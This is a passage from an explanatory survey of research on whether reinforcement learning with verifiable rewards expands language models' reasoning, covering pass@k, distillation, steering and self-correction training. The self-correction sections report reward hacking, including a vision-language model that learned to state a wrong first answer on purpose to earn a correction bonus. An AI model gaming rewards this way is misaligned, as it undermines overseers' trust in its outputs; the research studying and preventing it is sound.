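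The reported loss on AIME 2024 deserves less weight than the others. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model scored 93.3% and the ProRL model 83.3%. Random guessing would score nearly 100% with that many attempts, so this comparison can't separate reasoning from guessing. The losses outside mathematics are harder to dismiss, because many of those tasks have answers that are difficult to guess.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides with a two-stage theory. In this account, early training favours solutions that the model already finds, which narrows its range, and prolonged training then makes rarer solutions more common. Wu and colleagues saw nearly the opposite in a 300-step run. On Minerva and AIME 2025, the model solved more problems than before training at some intermediate points but fewer by the end. The run may have been too short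 to reach the second stage, but ProRL's much longer training also ended with more losses than gains, so more training alone doesn't seem to be enough.

### Training on problems the model keeps failing

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training spends most of its effort where pass@k has nothing left to gain. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, a reasonable estimate of its success rate is 1/8. Its pass@256 would then be

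1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 0.9999999999999986

More training on that problem can make success more dependable, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256. By contrast, raising a success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts pass@256 from 23% to 40%. More training on that problem can also narrow the range of the model's outputs and harm its performance on other problems. The estimate of 1/8 is rough, since a problem with a true rate of 1% also produces a success in about 8% of groups, but the argument still holds.

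Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided much of the drop in pass@256.

They then restricted training to problems on which all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, so they gave every wrong answer a fixed reward of −1, which made each sampled failure less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the hard benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. The model therefore improved without any correct solutions to those problems to learn from. It may have learned to avoid common mistakes. Alternatively, making its most common wrong answers less likely may have spread its attempts more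 widely, which would raise pass@256 even if its reasoning were no better.

For practical use, Chen and colleagues built a method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k and skips those with little left to give. These are the pass@256 scores:

| Test | Base model | REINFORCE | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
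| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On the first three tests, the method kept the range of problems the base model could solve but did not extend it. The method was still useful there because pass@1 rose by 9 to 13 points. The range clearly increased only on AIME 2025, where the 10-point gain equals three problems out of 30.

Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. During ordinary training, some of these became solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model starts solving new ones. These gains are hard to count because, even without this training, a model will by chance solve some of the problems it had failed if it gets a second round of attempts.

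### Borrowing from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model on a teacher's responses, so the model can learn from solutions it didn't find itself. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses. The distilled model scored well above the original at every number of attempts per problem. They conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, which training with reward has so far not done.

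Kim and colleagues think the teacher mainly contributes knowledge. They trained a small model on a teacher's responses, but only to problems the small model could already sometimes solve. Its accuracy rose, but the range of problems it could solve did not grow, and it did worse on the hardest ones, as models do under RLVR. DeepSeek's distilled model, which learned from about 800,000 responses, improved in both accuracy and range. The amount of text may explain part of that difference, since the comparison does not separate the effect of knowledge from that of everything else in the larger collection.

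Teaching a model with responses can also reveal what reward has changed. Kim and colleagues trained copies of the same base model on correct responses from two sources and tested them on new problems:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6% |
| Base model trained on its own correct responses | 63.4% |
| Base model after RLVR | 74.8% |
| Base model trained on the RLVR model's correct responses | 74.2% |

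If RLVR only made the base model's correct responses more common, the second row should look more like the third. The RLVR model's correct responses are evidently more useful to learn from than the base model's. Wen and colleagues got a similar result with a 32-billion-parameter model. These results show that such responses were not typical of the base model's correct ones, though it might still have been able to write them.

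Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine a small amount of teaching with much more reward training. They first give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then pick 10 problems that took more than 32 attempts and 10 that the model never solved, and train it on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20. Next, they run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to the model's current level, including some easier ones so that GRPO has successes to learn from. They run this whole cycle three times.

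This method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen demonstrations can't contain much mathematical knowledge, which suggests that they mainly showed the models a way of working, as the Countdown examples did for Llama. Two of the three tests were AIME exams, where guessing inflates pass@256, but guessing alone wouldn't explain why this method beat ordinary RLVR. The result does not show that reward alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve, because the teacher supplied the first successes.

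### Combining known skills

In all these experiments, nobody knows exactly what the base model had already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 small functions that alter a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts « » around each letter. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», while the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b». To get the right result, a model has to know both functions and apply them in the correct order.

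The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions one at a time. They then hid the definitions and trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the correct final string. Some runs used only single functions, and others included nested pairs. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in this second stage, nested up to six deep.

Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although training included no chains that long. When the researchers instead had the model imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it made almost no progress on longer chains.

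The skill even carried over to Countdown. A model that already knew the basic arithmetic but had trained on combinations only with strings solved 35% of Countdown problems that needed three steps.

Yuan and colleagues then plotted pass@k curves separately for each level of difficulty. The base model caught up on easy levels as k grew, but the trained model stayed well ahead on harder levels, where the base model almost never succeeded. They call the usual finding a "reranking illusion", because a benchmark made up mostly of problems the base model can already solve will hide a new skill. The trained model also ignored part of a chain or misread the order much less often, and most of its remaining failures were errors in applying a single function.

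This is the best evidence that reward can add an ability, and it is consistent with the idea that reward selects from what a model already does. The model must have solved some pairs before training, or GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce. It seems to have learned from them a general procedure, working from the innermost function outwards, that also applies to longer chains. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model pretrained only on text the researchers had generated. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

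In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended models' ability to chain modular arithmetic problems from two parts to between three and five, but only if the earlier training examples had included some two-part problems. Without them it brought no improvement, even though the model could already do each step separately. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results, which probably differ because their Llama model had already been trained on a lot of computer code, where nested functions are common.

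*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, and found that they usually failed when a problem needed two skills at once. In most cases, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new kind of strategy. Models apparently need training problems that require them to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. On three-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough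 for the combined task.

How well models learn to solve a problem depends on its shape as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree, with smaller calculations as its branches. Models learned balanced trees, which split the work evenly, before deep lopsided ones. They could use shapes absent from training, but stayed unreliable on heavily right-leaning trees, even when these were no deeper than other trees they could handle.

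### What pass@k can settle

Pass@k can show that a model is able to reach an answer, but failure in k attempts does not prove that it is unable to. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so any base model would eventually write any proof if given unlimited attempts. In that sense nothing a trained model does is new. But a program that types at random would also eventually write any proof, so success with unlimited attempts is not evidence that the base model could already reason.

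The useful question is therefore whether a model can solve a problem in a number of attempts that someone would actually make. Wu and colleagues count a problem as accessible if the chance of success per attempt is above some small threshold. The choice of threshold affects the conclusion. If training raised a success rate from one in a million to one in two, the model would appear to have gained an ability when tested with 256 attempts, but not with 10 million.

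Long tasks make such jumps plausible. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and the base model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, and reward only made each one more likely to go right. Anyone who needs the whole task done would still say the model can now do something it couldn't before.

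Most of the pass@k evidence comes from short mathematics problems and models with at most 32 billion parameters, which leave less room for such jumps. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) examines longer work, including software tasks on which every attempt by the base model failed and the trained model passed at least once. The researchers picked those tasks because the trained model had newly solved them, so they can't show how many tasks it could no longer solve. And if the base model had only a few attempts at each, it may have been able to solve some of them with more.

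## Which words and decisions reward training changes

Researchers have tested which words in a trained model's solutions matter by altering the base model's output during generation and measuring how much of training's benefit each change recovers.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a series of such tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. They first trained a copy with GRPO on mathematics problems and compared it with the original on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

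Training also changed how the model wrote. The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem". It used "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its responses were twice as long. Any of these changes might have caused the gain or just accompanied it.

### Borrowing one token in 25

The main test uses the two models to generate a solution together. At each step, both receive the same unfinished text, and each predicts the most likely next token. If the predictions match, the program samples the next token from the base model. If they differ, it adds the token the trained model predicted.

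The program used the trained model's choice at about 4% of positions. This raised pass@1 to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered 107% of the gain for this model, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Four percent of tokens is still about 250 decisions per response. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text that the base model continues, so an early change can affect everything after it. The joint responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's 6,504 and far longer than the base model's 3,248.

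One AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two cases, with 51 and 67 solutions. One joint response had just reached a total of 118 by adding these. The base model's preferred next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap, which showed that both cases include (0, 0) and led to the correct answer, 117. Working alone, the base model had failed this problem in all 16 attempts.

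A well-placed doubt doesn't always help. On a geometry problem, the trained model's "Wait" led to doubt about an unjustified assumption, but the model still kept the assumption and got the wrong answer.

Most of the borrowed tokens look much less important than these. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct joint responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 75% were ordinary rewordings, such as "maybe" for "perhaps". Another 12% changed the presentation of formulas, and fewer than 3% involved openings or reflective words such as "Wait". Many replacements may have had no effect on the answer, so the share of decisions that matter could be well below 4%.

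These results don't prove that the base model already knew how to solve the problems. If training had taught the model a useful theorem, the trained model might need only a few words to mention it, and the base model could then do the routine algebra. Token replacement would recover most of the gain even though training had added knowledge. The trained model also sometimes supplied mathematical content directly. In one response, it changed a side length from 0 to 6.

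The joint method also avoided some of the narrowing at the centre of the pass@k dispute. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. This suggests that a model can gain accuracy without losing as much variety as it does in ordinary training, though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. One drawback is that the method has to run both models at every step.

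### What "Alright" and "Wait" contribute

Every joint response began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues tested that word alone by making the base model start with it and giving no further help. In another control, they kept the opening but used the base model's own most likely token at each point of disagreement. This separates the benefit of the trained model's choices from the benefit of not sampling at random in uncertain places.

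| How the response was written | Pass@1 on AIME | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | – |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

A single opening word with no mathematical content recovered a third of the gain, probably by leading the base model to write in a style in which it works more carefully. The later replacements added 5.2 points, compared with 3.2 for the opening. Most of those 5.2 points came from the trained model's choice of words. The base model's own top tokens added only 1.5 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

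Cai and colleagues found a larger effect from a longer opening. When they gave a base model the first 20 tokens of a response from a simplified version of its trained counterpart, it performed nearly as well as the trained model. Twenty tokens is about a sentence, enough to begin interpreting the problem. The longest opening Zhang and colleagues tested, "Alright, I", is only three tokens, so the results don't directly conflict.

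Zhang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the later replacements with simple rules. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section right after a formula. Pass@1 fell to 4.5%. A similar rule for "Re", the start of words like "Re-examining", gave 4.3%, and both rules together gave 2.3%. Making "Re" more likely without forcing it didn't improve results either.

Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model used the word nearly as often and did much better. The rule applied more often on hard problems, but that explains only part of the failure. Even on problems that the base model could sometimes solve, responses with at least one insertion were correct 2.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for responses without one.

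The word "Wait" is therefore useful only in the right place. These rules were crude, though, and a rule with better timing might work. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which they did not run, that would keep only the replacements where the trained model produces a reflective word.

Identifying which tokens to change may be easier than choosing their replacements. The predictions of the base model and the reward-trained model differ most where the base model is unsure. A classifier that used only the base model's confidence could identify those positions very accurately, but it could not supply the right token.

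### Sharpening the base model without training

If reward mainly makes a model's likely solutions even more likely, a program might achieve the same thing by changing how it samples. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a method for this called *power sampling*. A base model gives each complete response x some probability p(x). Power sampling aims to draw responses in proportion to

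p(x)^α

where α is greater than 1. If α is 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model begins with A 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time it begins with B, then splits evenly between two continuations. The response beginning with A is the most likely, at 40%, and the other two have 30% each. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent picks B 84% of the time because it sharpens the first step separately, while power sampling picks A 61% of the time because it sharpens the probabilities of whole responses. Power sampling can therefore avoid a likely first step that leads only to unlikely continuations.

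Calculating these probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du's program instead writes a draft, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. If the model writes the new ending by ordinary sampling, the program accepts it with probability

min(1, (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1))

With α at 4, the program always accepts a more likely version and accepts one that is half as likely an eighth of the time. It repeats this many times while gradually extending the response. The method needs no training or answer key.

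Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on a programming test that was outside GRPO's training material. Zhang and colleagues found much smaller benefits when they used the method on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Test | Most likely token each time | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
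| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training across three base models. On AIME, it brought no consistent improvement, and Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with it than with ordinary sampling. The choice of models may explain some of the disagreement with Karan and Du, because one of their three was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH-500 score can also rise by about 20 points after a change of prompt or after training on random rewards.

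Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain that power sampling relies on likely responses being correct more often than unlikely ones. That is a reasonable assumption on MATH-500, where Qwen3-4B-Base is right 71% of the time. On AIME it is right about 10% of the time, so its most likely solution is often wrong, and sharpening would make that solution more common. This is a plausible explanation for the weak results, but nobody has separated it from the practical problems of sampling long responses. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours likely text may also favour repetition.

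Later versions of power sampling are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, on tests that include MATH-500 but not AIME. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the base model is uncertain, because sharpening changes little elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar on AIME, rewriting only at positions where their classifier predicted that the trained model would differ from the base model. Pass@1 was 9.8%, no better than ordinary sampling. So on these problems, the trained model seems to add something that the base model's probabilities don't contain, at least in a form these samplers can use.

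### Learning when to use a skill

Other experiments change a model's internal activity instead of its words. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates this activity into signals called features, which researchers then try to interpret. In *steering*, a program adds a chosen signal to this activity while the model is writing.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used these tools to separate learning how to carry out a step, such as checking a result, from learning when to do it. They sorted sentences from each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, then found a signal for each category that would push the base model towards that kind of step. During a test, the base model wrote the solution, while the trained model's activity determined which signal to add and when.

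Steering recovered about 76% of the gain on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The program steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. Steering recovered about 11% for four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones.

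This is better evidence for existing skills than token replacement, because a dozen general signals can't contain the solution to a particular problem. But the method doesn't fully separate "how" from "when". The researchers fitted the signals to predict the trained model's next token wherever the two models disagreed, so the signals may also carry some of what the trained model had learned about how to reason. The low figure for distilled models could also mean that a few signals are a poor way to describe what those models learned.

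In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) show that steering can work where inserting words fails. They strengthened a feature associated with surprise, as in "Oh!", in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Its accuracy on the Countdown number game rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and it checked its work and backtracked more often. Strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less. Unlike the "Wait" rules, steering doesn't dictate which words appear or where. But this model had already learned to reason from R1's responses, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary base model can do.

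### Formatting first, arithmetic later

Some of the changes from reward training have little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the same set of features through 600 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The features that grew most were active on arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. About 86% of the total growth happened in the first 50 steps.

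The reward required a correct answer inside a specified wrapper, so Du and colleagues scored responses both with and without that requirement. They also tried adding the strengthened features to the untrained model:

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After the short run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
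| Before training, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Accuracy more than tripled on the training score, but it rose by only 3.3 points, within the margin of error, when answers were graded regardless of format. Most of the measured gain therefore came from putting answers the model could already find into a form the checker accepted. Steering achieved the same result without any training.

After 2,000 more training steps, however, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98% of responses used the wrapper. Formatting can't explain the rise in accuracy, so the model had probably become better at reaching correct answers.

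Du and colleagues also looked at 29 grade-school problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards. On its first attempt, the untrained model always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers drew 64 random samples per problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of the individual samples were correct. These problems show how reward can make an occasional success dependable, but they are too easy to test whether reward can teach something new.

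Improvements in arithmetic were harder to copy than improvements in formatting. Du and colleagues identified features that the trained model relied on for calculation. Removing them lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained in training. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. Adding them at a constant strength apparently could not replace activity that responds to each step of the calculation.

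### A small change in the weights

Cai and colleagues found that keeping only one direction of change for each of a model's many grids of numbers preserved most of the gain, once they enlarged each change to match the size of the full one. The resulting update is much simpler than the original but still changes parameters throughout the network.

Their figure of over 99% slightly overstates how much of the improvement survives, because it compares final accuracies rather than gains. If training raised a score from 70% to 84%, a simplified model with 99% of the final accuracy would score 83.2%, which still keeps nearly all of the gain (about 94%).

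The same simplification failed for distillation, preserving only 1.5% of the distilled model's accuracy on MATH-500. A score that low means the procedure broke the model as well as removing what it had learned. Distillation changes the parameters far more than reward does, and forcing such a large change into one direction may itself do damage. That possibility weakens the comparison as evidence that distillation teaches something more complicated than reward does.

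Nearly all of these experiments measure gains in mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues tested individual words in only one 4-billion-parameter model. Cai and colleagues, however, also trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play Kuhn poker, a simple card game, against itself. The fully trained model won 65% of its games against a small Gemini model, and the simplified model won 62%.

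## Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Rewarding final answers makes reflective words more common, but much of that reflection doesn't fix any mistakes. A natural next step is to reward the correction itself. Researchers were working on this before R1-Zero because asking models to correct themselves had worked poorly.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again in the light of the review. Accuracy fell for every model they tested. These are some of the results:

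| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-2, grade-school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier papers had reported large gains from much the same procedure, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore revised only wrong answers and couldn't spoil a right one. Under these conditions, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose to 89.7% instead of collapsing. Some of that rise requires no insight, because the test is multiple choice and replacing a wrong answer with another option will sometimes give the right one.

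The wording of the prompt also mattered. Llama-2 lost 18.5 points in the first round when asked for "any serious problems", but only 4 when asked to verify its answer and explain. None of the prompts produced a gain, though. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right, which would lead them to change correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Why imitation failed

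*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method developed at Google DeepMind. The model attempts a problem, then receives a second prompt to correct its solution, with a warning that it might contain an error. This prompt is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. SCoRe scores both attempts against an answer key during training, but the model has no answer key at test time.

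Before any training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of 500 problems from MATH right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. It fixed 23 wrong answers and made 79 right ones wrong.

The researchers first collected Gemini's successful revisions, as STaR had collected successful reasoning, and trained the model to reproduce them. The model then changed right answers to wrong ones on 19.6% of all problems, up from 15.8%. This makes sense, since every example showed a change. Adding examples in which both answers were right cut that share to 2.2%, but the share of problems the model fixed also fell, from 5.4% to 2.6%. The researchers also trained a model on artificial corrections, made by pairing wrong solutions with right ones. When they added examples in which both answers were right, that model neither corrected any wrong answers nor changed any right ones to wrong.

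A second problem was that the examples contained mistakes made by the model that wrote them, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. As training on the artificial corrections continued, the model got better at fixing a stored set of first attempts but worse at fixing its own.

### What the four outcomes pay

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model always revises its own current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved and the gap between them didn't grow. The model learned to answer well the first time and then keep that answer.

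Rewarding a model only for its second answer may not teach it to correct itself. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. A reward of r₂ alone is 1 both when the model corrects a wrong first answer and when it gets the answer right immediately and repeats it. On training problems, a model can do equally well with either strategy, and the second strategy doesn't require it to find any errors.

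SCoRe has two stages to prevent this. Stage I rewards the second answer while a strong KL penalty keeps the first close to what the untrained model would write. The model can't gain much by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to revise. Stage II rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. This table uses α = 2 as an example and leaves out the KL penalty:

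| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the last answer only | Reward for both | Reward for both, plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 1 | −1 |

For any given first answer, the bonus triples the difference in total reward between a right and a wrong second answer. Correcting a wrong first answer raises the total from 0 to 3, and changing a right one to a wrong one lowers it from 2 to −1.

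The table also contains a loophole, because a wrong answer followed by a right one pays more than two right answers. Adding up the terms gives a total of

(1 + α)r₂ − (α − 1)r₁

so whenever α is above 1, a right first answer lowers the total if the second answer would be right anyway. Honest mistakes still don't pay. With α = 2, being wrong first is worthwhile only if the model then fixes the answer more than two-thirds of the time, and the trained model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers on MATH. The loophole is useful only to a model that could get the problem right and writes a wrong answer first.

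SCoRe partly protects against a model failing its first attempt on purpose to earn the bonus for correcting it. In Stage II, the first attempt still earns its own reward, a KL penalty applies to both attempts, and the bonus is added to the second attempt's reward. Failing first would gain nothing if the algorithm judged each attempt only by its own reward, but the paper's objective adds the two rewards together, so the protection is incomplete. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, which is good evidence that the model did not learn to fail on purpose.

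### How much SCoRe improved correction

Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming problems and tested it on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems.

| Model | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
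| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In the main result, the change in accuracy from first to second answer on MATH improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. But 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model fixed only six more problems out of 500 than before, although it also had fewer wrong answers to fix. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers, and the model fixed about 12 more problems out of 164.

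A model given ordinary reward training on single answers is a tougher comparison for SCoRe. It scored 61.8% on MATH at the first attempt, but only 59.4% after being asked to revise. SCoRe's final 64.4% is 2.6 points above that model's first attempt, though it takes two attempts to reach. The extra attempt seems to be a good use of computing power. With a majority vote over 32 solutions per problem, drawing all 32 independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 and revising each one raised it by 10.5.

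The bonus had a modest effect. Without it, the second answer was right 62.6% of the time, which is nine fewer problems solved. Leaving out Stage I led to 15 fewer correct answers. The researchers trained for only one round of revision, so the results don't show whether a third attempt would help.

### Failing first on purpose

The loophole is a problem in other designs. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) worked with a model that answers questions about images and writes its first and second answers in one response, separated by a marker. They tried a reward of 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers and −0.25 for a right answer followed by a wrong one.

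After about 200 training steps, the model began to state a wrong first answer despite reasoning correctly, and then make a trivial correction. Training became unstable and the model's reasoning got worse overall. The single-response format probably made these staged corrections easier to learn, because if one score covers the whole response, a high score for a wrong answer followed by a right one also reinforces the tokens that stated the wrong answer.

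*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports the same exploit in its own code. In its setup, a model answers, is challenged and then gives a final answer. The researchers therefore check that first-answer accuracy doesn't fall during training. They also measure how often the final answer just copies the challenger's, since a model that always gives in could appear to correct itself. Copying fell from 69% without a reward for the exchange to 39–42% with one.

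Ding and colleagues' solution, called Octopus, has two stages. In the first, the reward updates only the tokens after the marker, which excludes the first answer, and a KL penalty keeps that answer from changing much. In the second, the reward also applies to the first answer, but only in responses where this doesn't conflict with learning to correct.

Examples of successful correction are also scarce. Even when "Wait" was appended to its responses, an existing reasoning model corrected only 0.3% of its answers and spoiled 0.2%. Octopus makes more examples by recombining responses. It samples eight responses to a question, cuts each at the marker, and can then join any first half to any second half, giving 64 combinations. If four of the first halves are wrong and four of the second halves are right, 16 of the combinations show a successful correction, even if none of the original eight did.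 Training uses 16 responses, including the original eight, chosen to balance good and bad outcomes.

Each second half has to be a complete solution for the joins to make sense, which may teach the model to solve the problem again rather than find the mistake. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 1.0 point more than the best ordinary RLVR method across seven tests, and each training step took 28% less time. The model had also learned the two-answer format from examples that a larger model wrote with access to the correct answers, so its performance isn't due to reward alone.

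### Rewarding the check as well as the answer

Another approach is to score the model's judgement of its own work. This addresses the weakness that Huang and colleagues identified, which answer-only training doesn't seem to remove. According to *FABSVer* (2026), several studies have found that models trained with RLVR often judge their own wrong solutions to be correct.

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided each response into attempts and checks. The model tries again if a check marks the attempt as wrong and stops if it marks the attempt as right. They first taught each model this routine with 3,000 to 5,000 examples built around its own failed attempts. The training skipped over those failed attempts, so the model learned to write the checks and the final solution but not the errors.

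S²R then compared two kinds of reward. One gave the whole response +1 or −1 depending on whether its last answer was right. The other gave +1 or −1 to each attempt for being right or wrong, and to each check for judging the attempt correctly or incorrectly. Adding up these step rewards would give the model no reason to avoid a first mistake. A right attempt and a correct check total 2, but so do a wrong attempt (−1), a check that catches it (+1), a right attempt (+1) and a final correct check (+1). S²R avoids this by judging each step only on its own reward, compared with other steps that followed the same history of successes and failures. A deliberate mistake is then penalized at the step where it occurs, whatever comes later.

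Rewarding each step was particularly good at making the intermediate checks and corrections more accurate, which may help weaker models. Rewarding only the final answer worked better for more capable models. In the best-known result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH-500, but changing the prompt can also raise that model's score by nearly 20 points. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained on a similar amount of text from QwQ, a stronger reasoning model. That version scored 80.2%, only seven problems fewer.

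In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced RISE, a method that trains a model to solve problems and check solutions as separate tasks at the same time. The model solves a batch of problems, and its solutions are scored against an answer key. Some of these solutions then go into a new prompt that asks the model to critique them and predict their scores. The model earns a reward when its prediction matches the score already assigned, so the checking task needs no extra labels.

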